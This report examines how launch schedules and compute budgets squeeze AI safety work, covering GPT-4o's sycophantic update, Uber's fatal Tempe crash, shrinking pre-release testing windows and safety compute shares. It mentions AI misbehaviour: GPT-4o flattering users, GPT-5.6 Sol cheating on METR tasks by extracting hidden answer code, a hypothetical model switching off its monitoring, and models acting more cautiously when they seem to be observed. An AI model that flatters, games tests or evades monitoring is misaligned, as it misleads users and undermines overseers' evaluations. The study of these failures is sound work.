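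Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it hadn't asked these testers to look for it, and none of its pre-launch tests measured it.

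OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and the unease of a few experts. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later admitted that this was the wrong call. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the experts.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

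Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concludes from OpenAI's statements that it released the update prematurely. That seems right in that the company needed more tests, but OpenAI's account mentions no deadline. It describes a decision like the one in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which a company favors what it can measure over what it can't. A fixed date would have made the same choice more likely, since nobody could have said how many more weeks the experts needed to explain their unease.

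The episode also shows how a reliability fault can become a safety fault. A user who gets too much praise for a poem loses little, but the same sycophancy may harm someone who is thinking of stopping a medicine or confronting a relative. OpenAI names mental health, emotional dependence and risky behaviour as concerns.

OpenAI's review process made the problem worse by treating the two kinds of fault differently. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide. It used tests for invented facts and deception mainly to track progress, and they did not directly block a launch. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat faults in reliability and personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when it couldn't measure them well. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy and to let volunteers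 try some updates early.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's self-driving cars had the opposite problem of reacting to dangers that weren't there, and Uber made them react less. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main source on the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

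The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber's software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and discarded the record of her movements each time. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software didn't identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then it delayed braking for a second, while the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms might cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres.

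By then, avoiding Herzberg would have taken harder braking than Uber's system allowed. The system also wasn't designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. When the second was up, it therefore sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

Uber had removed two other protections, for different reasons:

| Protection | What Uber had done | Reason it gave | After the crash |
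|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking by Uber's system | Delayed it by one second | False alarms | Removed the delay, and allowed hard braking to soften a crash |
| Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking | Switched them off in self-driving mode | Radar interference and possible conflicts over the brakes | Left them on |
| Second person in the car | Removed in autumn 2017 | One person could do both jobs with a new tablet, so Uber could run more cars | Restored |

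Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. With Volvo's own braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while she streamed a television show on her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak supervision of operators. Uber had delayed the car's braking on the assumption that an alert person would step in, but it had also removed the colleague who might have kept that person alert. This resembles Rasmussen's account of how organisations wear down their layers of defence.

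The evidence of schedule pressure comes from journalists. Business Insider reported in November 2018, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees, that the leaders of Uber's self-driving unit feared the company's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close it. They planned to take him for a ride in about April 2018 and to hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year. In November 2017 a product manager set a goal for the demonstration of no more than one "bad experience" per ride. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* says Uber used this term when a car braked too hard, jerked or might have startled its passengers. In one week of March 2017, a year before the crash, the cars averaged only two miles between such events on one of their two Arizona routes.

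Two days after the manager set the goal, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They gave safety as the reason, writing that a sudden manoeuvre could cause an accident if the operator didn't take over and other drivers weren't paying attention. The timing is suspicious, and one employee pointed out to Business Insider that gentler responses might also produce a smoother ride. A few weeks later the engineers restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

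Other reports also describe the pressure. Autofile, relaying the *New York Times*, reports that Uber aimed to offer a driverless service by the end of 2018 and wanted to give Khosrowshahi a ride without glitches. Fortune (2018) reports that Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one despite safety concerns among staff. Business Insider's sources described bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, which Uber said had applied to only a few people and had since ended. The unit's leaders later played down the investigation to staff, according to Business Insider.

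Uber clearly accepted more danger to get fewer false alarms. The planned demonstrations were plausibly part of the reason, but this has not been proved. Software that could tell a person from a shadow would have been a better remedy, but it would have taken longer. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it had removed the braking delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph.

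### Which faults a company can repair after launch

Companies can often restore reliability after cutting it, which is a major advantage over cutting safety work. For instance, when requests to Claude Fable 5.2 began to fail on 27 November 2026, Anthropic deployed a fix six minutes after first posting about the errors (*Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026).

Faults that only make answers worse take longer:

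| Fault | What users noticed | Time until the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit in Claude Code | Poorer code | 4 days |
| GPT-4o update | Flattery | About 5 days |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | Forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |
| Misrouted Claude requests | Occasional bad answers | 30 days, longer on some platforms |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code | Less intelligent answers | 34 days |

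These are only five cases from two companies, but they suggest that intermittent faults last longer than obvious ones. The effort setting lasted longest, probably because Anthropic had chosen it and needed persuading that it was a mistake. In both of Anthropic's episodes, the early complaints looked much like the usual variation in user reports.

Developers are tempted to launch early when they expect to be able to fix problems quickly. Suppose a service gives 10 million answers a day, and a rushed launch makes an extra 1 per cent of them wrong for five days. That is 500,000 bad answers. If each costs the company 50 cents in refunds and lost custom, the total is $250,000, which may be far less than a week's delay would cost. But if one in every 100,000 of those answers leads to a serious injury, five people are hurt before the fix. The company may leave these injuries out of its calculation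 because they are much harder to trace to a bad answer than cancelled subscriptions are.

Fixing a released product also depends on users noticing the fault, and they won't report a wrong answer that they believe. Sycophancy is especially hard to catch this way because users may enjoy it, as OpenAI's A/B test suggested. The company found out within days only because the flattery was so crude. A milder version might have kept its good ratings and stayed in the product.

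## Shortening safety tests

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it appeared in ordinary conversation. Hardly any of them would have discovered whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. Testers have to look for that kind of danger deliberately, and what they find depends partly on how long they have between receiving a model and its release.

### What testers do with 20 days

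The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. A hypothetical team might divide them like this:

| Step | Working days |
|---|---|
| Get access to the model and connect the test software | 2 |
| Build tests for skills the previous model lacked | 5 |
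| Run the tests | 3 |
| Try to draw out hidden abilities | 4 |
| Wait while the developer fixes the faults | 4 |
| Retest the final version | 2 |

Testers ideally start with a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse dangerous requests, because a refusal doesn't show what the model knows. They also need new tests for skills that earlier models lacked. If a model can plan a laboratory experiment and the previous one couldn't, there may be no test for that skill yet.

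Finding a model's hidden abilities takes time. A model that fails at a hacking task may succeed with better tools, more attempts or a little extra training, and a criminal with months to experiment might find the combination that a tester missed in an afternoon. Retesting after each fix also matters, because every fix changes the model and can cause a new fault.

If the company cuts the window to five days, setup still takes two, and running the old tests takes the other three. The testers build no new tests, have no time to draw out hidden abilities, and never test the repaired model. But they can still report a full set of scores, so these omissions are hard to detect from the results.

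Some dangers also take many runs to appear. Suppose a model tries to switch off its monitoring software in one of every 1,000 runs, and the testers can make 200 runs a day. They have a 45 per cent chance of seeing this within three days and a 98 per cent chance within 20 days.

Deeper access to a model can make up for some of the lost testing time. Testers who can read the probability that the model gives to each possible next word can find out how likely a rare answer is without asking the same question thousands of times. Companies worry that outsiders could use these probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes such access as highly limited.

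A short testing period doesn't always mean that a developer has cut safety work. A minor update to a model that testers already know well may need much less than 20 days.

### GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Testers later told the *Financial Times* that they had six months with GPT-4 and found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months (TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) summarises the report). A one-month test would have missed those capabilities. This is the clearest known example of what extra time can uncover, though we don't know what the testers found or how hard they had looked in the first weeks.

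In May 2024 some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush GPT-4o through a new set of tests for catastrophic harm. Three people told the *Washington Post* (reprinted in the *Sun Journal*) that OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date and that, before the tests began, the company had invited staff to a launch party.

OpenAI's safety tests for GPT-4 Omni took one week. "We basically failed at the process," one source said (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*). A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*). A company spokesperson acknowledged that the launch had been stressful (Windows Central).

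This is unusually good evidence that a fixed date shortened safety tests, because people inside the company described both the date and its effect on testing. But outside experts had also been testing early versions of GPT-4o since the beginning of March, about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May. Comparing GPT-4's six months with GPT-4o's one week therefore exaggerates how much testing fell.

In April 2025, eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models told the *Financial Times* that they now had only days for safety tests. Testers reportedly had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model. One person testing o3 said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also covers the *Financial Times* report.

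METR, however, wrote that its work on o3 and the smaller model o4-mini took three weeks. Both accounts could be true, since a company can give one group access to a model long before another group.

### Access times from 2024 to 2026

Developers and testers sometimes publish how long a test took. miclchen collected these statements in a table with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked some of them by hand. The testers in the table include SecureBio, which tests for biological dangers, and Britain's AISI.

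| Release | Model | Tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Mostly one week |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | METR | 3 weeks |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | Less than a week |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks |
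| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 8 days |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. No other model in the table had a testing window as long as the European code recommends.

These times haven't declined steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks during 2025, then fell to two. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days in less than three months. If the accounts of GPT-4 are right, the largest drop came before these changes.

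The table omits models for which neither the developer nor the testers published testing times, and testers may have had less time with those models. It includes no Google models, partly because Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, as *Frontier AI Auditing* notes.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the best public example of a safety test that didn't fit the release schedule. Apollo Research received one version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that "developing these experiments would have taken a significant amount of time". Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this. It had also admitted giving testers "fairly short notice" for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the next two testing periods it gave AISI were hardly longer.

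### Shared connections and costly tests

Testers with five days of access to a model may get much less than five days of testing. Axios reported in July 2026 that researchers often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can run large tests. If four groups share a connection that allows 200 runs a day, each gets 50, and each group's chance of catching the one-in-1,000 behaviour in three days falls from 45 to 14 per cent.

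Companies have a security reason for some of these limits, because they make it harder to copy sensitive material in bulk. Apollo accepted such a limit when it examined the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). But a developer with spare chips can give each group its own allowance, though it probably has few to spare just before a launch.

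Safety tests are getting more expensive. Many models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the results no longer show which are more capable. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments for such flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, or $1 million to $2 million for twenty.

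One AI company dismissed his concern and told him its model could search for new flaws on the open internet. That would save money, but the model would then be probing other people's systems as part of a safety test.

Models can also spoil a test by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length, in human working time, of the programming tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

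METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend in AI. More days would have helped only if METR could have used them to build tasks that were harder to cheat on.

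### Testing one version and releasing another

Developers can save time by giving testers an early version while training continues. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Financial Times*' sources also complained about testing early versions. Later training may add abilities that the testers never saw, but waiting for the final version leaves little time to fix problems. A careful developer would test early and repeat the most important tests on the final version.

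Testers also learn different things from testing a model with safeguards and testing it without them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI had reported both kinds of test for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported only tests without the full safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google had reported only tests with them for Gemini 1.5.

The researchers then gave four models questions about dangerous chemistry, and rewrote the questions as requests that a would-be poisoner might make. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 per cent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 per cent. Both tests were needed to show that o1 refused more often than GPT-4o but could reveal about as much to someone who got around its safeguards.

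A company can also release a model before it publishes the safety report. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, 87 days after the launch. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model's first safety document. xAI published its report on Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate report, saying that it was not a frontier model.

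The record since then is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) came out on 26 June, the day of the launch. Anthropic also wrote a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR (2026) published its review of that report on 12 March, five weeks after the model's release.

A company that publishes its test results late may have finished the tests on time and been slow to write them up. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a study of tests for social harms such as bias, found that developers published 13 per cent of their own results after release, and that these later reports tended to be more thorough. By then, however, many people may already have chosen and used the model.

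### Models without their safeguards

A company's staff may use a model well before the public does. On 29 September 2026, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that this was often happening without adequate protection. Chan said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that the companies had not deployed internal safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He added that published tests may not represent how the models were really used.

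OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged running models without the usual safeguards during tests in which the models broke into other companies' systems. Testers often have to remove safeguards to see what a model can do, so this wasn't necessarily a shortcut. It becomes one when the company doesn't isolate the model securely enough instead. Chan said the missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" in recent incidents, but he didn't name a case, and the companies' admissions concern tests rather than everyday use by staff.

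### Whether automation makes up for lost days

Developers reply that they can now test faster. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness (TechBriefly).

This is partly convincing, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and grade the answers, which would take people weeks. But running the tests and retesting the final version account for only five days of the 20-day plan. If automation made both ten times faster, the team would still need 15.5 days. To finish in five days, the whole process, including the repairs, would have to become four times faster.

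AI agents might do some of the safety testing, because they can now write test software and look for ways around safeguards. They could also quickly repeat human testers' oversights, and OpenAI's automated tests had already missed GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users.

The companies also reply that testing continues after release. Outside experts kept testing GPT-4o until late June 2024, about six weeks after its launch. Testing after release works reasonably well for faults that do little damage in the first weeks, but badly for open-weight models, which the company can't recall.

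Companies could settle much of this argument by publishing, for each model, how many tests they ran, on which day testers found each serious fault, and which faults came to light only after release. Suppose an earlier model had 24 serious faults, and 20 days of testing found 22 of them. For a similar model with a five-day window, the figures might look like either of the last two rows:

| Process | Found in days 1–5 | Found in days 6–20 | Found after release |
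|---|---|---|---|
| Old tests, 20 days | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Automated tests, 5 days, if they replace the lost time | 21 | – | 3 |
| Automated tests, 5 days, if they don't | 13 | – | 11 |

The last column is the least reliable, because people find faults after release only if they look for them or get hurt. More capable models may also contain more faults, so the comparison works best between similar models. A company could get a clearer answer by secretly planting a few known faults in a model and recording how many the testers find, and when.

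No developer seems to publish data of this kind regularly. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly confirm or disprove. Until they do, outsiders have little to go on besides the number of days spent testing, which is a crude measure.

### Testing by invitation

Most outside testers can't demand more time because they have no right to access the model. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short testing periods, limited access and expensive tests are all "downstream" of companies' voluntary control over access. A company that grants more time gives testers more chance to find something embarrassing, and its rivals may grant less.

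METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies supply the access and computing credits it needs, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

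Governments can restrict access too. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when Kelly wrote. METR lists an evaluation of Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic on the day of the release, so at least one outside group had access to the model. But AISI, which had usually tested major models before release, apparently couldn't do so this time because of a request from another country's government.

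### Harm before release

A longer testing period just before release can prevent harm from outsiders who would misuse a model. It may come too late to prevent the danger Marius Hobbhahn described, in which a model does damage while its developers are still training or testing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the incident at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

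Apollo adds that the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model, and testers can't examine those through a connection to the model. The model may also behave differently when it knows it is being tested. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, gave models identical tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously. If models also answer testers more cautiously, another week of testing could produce more evidence of good behaviour without making the model any safer.

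OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it did not name a partner or set terms at the time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). It began a pilot with Apollo in November, and by early December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the group's access, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

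annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes moving the window itself. A developer would register each substantially more capable version with an auditor and use it only for safety tests for at least ten days, a period that might later rise to 90. The wait would need to grow because some problems, such as those involving long tasks or many cooperating agents, rarely show up in short tests. Training could continue in the meantime. The developer would lose some days of help from its newest model, but it would no longer gain anything by leaving the tests until the week before launch.

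## Dividing computing power between safety and everything else

A safety team with enough time can still lack computing power. Besides testing finished models, it uses compute to train safeguards, study why models misbehave and try out ways of controlling them. This work continues between launches and uses the same supply of chips as training the next model and serving paying customers.

### Who gets the chips

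Most of a developer's chips go to training new models, serving customers and running research experiments, in which staff test ideas on a small scale before using them in the big training run. Safety work is spread across all three, since it includes training models to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring what customers do and running safety experiments.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development (R&D) and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the R&D compute probably went on experiments and unreleased models. A company can shrink or postpone an experiment without breaking anything. So when managers refuse chips to a safety team, they have probably decided that something else matters more, even if they blame a shortage.

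Safety teams are at a disadvantage when managers divide up computing power. Suppose a safety team asks for 1,000 chips for four weeks, or 672,000 chip-hours. At $2.50 an hour, that costs almost $1.7 million. If customers pay $2 for every dollar of chip time, the same chips could bring in almost $3.4 million. A coding team can promise a higher score on a test whose results buyers read, while the safety team can promise only to find out whether there is a problem, and finding one may delay the launch.

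*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI's leaders set each team's compute budget every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute, for new projects. Flex compute matters a lot to safety researchers because they can't predict what they will find. A company that matched Anthropic's recent pace of a major release every 26 days could release three models in the 13 weeks between budgets.

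### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever and senior researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort".

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests for flex compute, even though its total budget was far below the promised level. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the rejections, but others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control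 a stronger one. One source said that the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team of about 25 people, moving its members to other jobs. Leike wrote, "Sometimes we were struggling for compute." OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Kahn's sources were anonymous and mostly sympathetic to the team, but they agreed on the main point, and Leike made his complaint publicly.

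They disagreed about when the shortage of compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned within days. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the shortage worsened partly because the team's most influential defender had tried and failed to remove the chief executive. Either way, the team had to argue for chips every quarter, even though OpenAI had promised it compute.

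The promise was also very loosely worded. One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the last year. The difference is large, and it grows with the company. OpenAI's data centres used 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If the end of 2023 is a fair stand-in for the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", the three readings give:

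| Reading of the promise | Power for the team | Share of OpenAI's capacity, end of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 40 megawatts | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% in every year | 10 megawatts | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 2 megawatts at first | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The stand-in figure may be too low, because OpenAI may already have signed contracts for chips that arrived later. But even on the most generous reading, the promised 20 per cent of the compute secured by July 2023 would have been only a few per cent of the company's compute by the end of 2025.

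In 2024, after disbanding the team, OpenAI wrote that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, and that it was still keeping it. This is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which introduced the team and the 20 per cent in the same sentence. The broader interpretation also makes the promise much easier to keep, since OpenAI could count work on ordinary content filters. The company does not seem to have published figures showing whether it kept the promise under either interpretation.

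According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's compute. If so, the team got between a twentieth and a tenth of what most readers of the announcement would have expected. On the last reading in the table, though, OpenAI could claim it was on schedule. This shows that a public promise was too weak to protect safety compute when other teams wanted it, but it doesn't show that a particular launch took the team's chips.

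### Anthropic's 6 per cent

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used about 6 per cent of its AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July. AI-driven R&D used about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The two figures may overlap, since an AI agent can run a safety experiment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each developer measure how it allocates its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee its AI agents.

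The 6 per cent is a share of research compute, so it excludes the compute used to serve customers. If research took half of Anthropic's compute that week, safety research took about 3 per cent of the total. A company may also count monitoring customers' conversations for misuse as part of serving them, in which case the 6 per cent would exclude one of its main safeguards.

Anthropic's figure covers a single week, so it could overstate or understate the company's average. For example, a company that launches a model every eight weeks might use 4 per cent of its research compute for safety for six weeks, then 20 per cent for the two weeks before launch. Its average would be 8 per cent, but a one-week snapshot would show either 4 or 20.

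Anthropic also chose the week and did the classifying itself. It plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like these, which should make later figures more credible. It says it expects its numbers would change if developers agreed to slow down together.

Safety's 6 per cent share of research computing is a large sum of money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) reports that computing power and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. If half of this went on research, safety work used about $300 million in three months, compared with the $433 million the whole company spent in 2023.

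No other large developer seems to have published a comparable share. Epoch AI has divided spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, other compute, staff and other costs where data were available, but its breakdown has no category for safety. Even the total is unclear for Google DeepMind and Meta, because Epoch AI could not fully separate computing for their most advanced models from computing for the parent companies' older businesses, such as recommending advertisements.

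Anthropic therefore has the only published figure. Its rivals may devote less to safety, so it would be unfair to treat 6 per cent as evidence that the company neglects safety compared with them. The figure also doesn't establish that 6 per cent is enough.

### How one company can report 4, 6, 8 or 12 per cent

Anthropic argues that compute is one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). This is true of total compute, because there are plenty of records of a data centre's chips and electricity use, but it is much harder to verify what the chips were used for.

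Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could classify its compute as part of a plan to slow AI by moving chips away from capability research. The company would log every job with its chip-hours, owner and the code or data it used. It would then convert different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs with the help of AI and human reviewers, and estimate how much compute sat idle. In their invented example, research that improves capabilities takes 64 per cent of all compute and other research takes 4 per cent. Software that checks for misuse by customers takes another 4 per cent, and serving customers takes most of the rest.

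If all the other research in this example is safety research, the company could truthfully report several very different safety shares:

| What the company counts as safety | What it compares this with | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research | Research compute | 6% |
| Safety research and misuse checks | All compute | 8% |
| Safety research, plus a sixteenth of the capability research because it also helps safety | Research compute | 12% |

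The last row is the hardest to police. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. So does a better method of catching a model that cheats on its training tasks, since the model then has to learn the tasks properly. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Their rule suits their aim of stopping companies from hiding capability research under another name, but it would undercount work that reduces danger. A company that wants to look careful would prefer to count any work that improves safety as safety research.

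They suggest that each disclosure describe about 30 projects from outside capability research, chosen at random but weighted towards larger ones, so that outsiders can judge whether the projects are labelled correctly. Even with stronger auditing, they expect an error of about 6 per cent if companies try hard to cheat. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, the error could be larger than the entire safety budget in their example. Outsiders might still be able to detect a large shift in capability research, but not a rise in safety research from 4 to 5 per cent.

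An alternative is to count publications. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke measures the share of companies' research posts that concern safety. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate site, which the count probably missed. Finke thinks a better version would use research papers and perhaps weight them by the number of authors. Even that version would miss most testing and security work, which companies rarely publish, and it would count a short note as much as a year-long project unless somebody estimated the effort behind each.

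### When compute quadruples

Even a perfectly measured share would not show whether a company has enough safety compute, because the total is growing so fast:

| Year | OpenAI's compute spending | Anthropic's compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $0.4 billion |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | $50 billion expected | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter |

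The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports that Epoch AI uses in its estimates, and OpenAI's figure for 2026 comes from its president's testimony, which Epoch AI cites. You's estimate of recent growth is about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

If a company's compute quadruples and its safety share stays the same, its safety compute quadruples too. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the safety work has grown. If the company now has six times as many models to test, each model gets two-thirds as much compute as before. If each test also needs twice as much compute, because more capable models work on longer tasks, each model gets a third as many tests.

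For Anthropic, the growth in spending and the growth in releases roughly cancel out. By 新智元's count, the company released major models almost 1.8 times as often between late July and September as in the first half of 2026. The midpoints of those periods are about five months apart, and spending that grows fourfold in a year grows by a little under 1.8 times in five months. If safety's share of spending on computing stayed constant, the company would have spent about the same amount on safety compute per release. Cheaper chips would let that money buy more compute, while testing internal versions that the company never releases would leave less for each release.

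The danger may also grow with the computing power spent on capabilities. If a company with $1 billion of research compute spends 6 per cent of it on safety, it has $60 million for safety and $940 million for everything else. If its compute budget quadruples and the share stays the same, it has $240 million for safety and $3.76 billion for everything else. If more capable models are much harder to make safe, as in the version of Jensen and colleagues' model where θ is above 1, a constant share will not be enough to keep the models as safe as before.

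### Chips without researchers

More chips help only if there are people to use them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt, for the rate of progress in AI software:

progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means research work by people or by AI. If safety research followed the same formula, quadrupling a team's compute without adding staff would raise its output by only 87 per cent, while quadrupling both compute and staff would quadruple its output.

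The formula also suggests how much research the Superalignment team may have lost. With a tenth of the compute it expected, the same 25 people would have produced about 35 per cent as much research, and with a twentieth, about 26 per cent. These estimates are rough because Greenblatt's formula describes progress in making AI more capable, and because some safety experiments, such as studying how a very large model behaves, are impossible below a certain size.

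Other safety work uses little or no computing power. A biologist who judges whether a model's answer would help someone grow a virus needs time and expertise, and guarding a server room takes no compute at all. For a harder hacking test, Chris Canal would have had to buy unpublished software flaws, which cost at least $50,000 each and would have required almost no compute until the tests began. A company could have a low safety compute share because it spends heavily on people, or a high one because it runs the same automated test millions of times.

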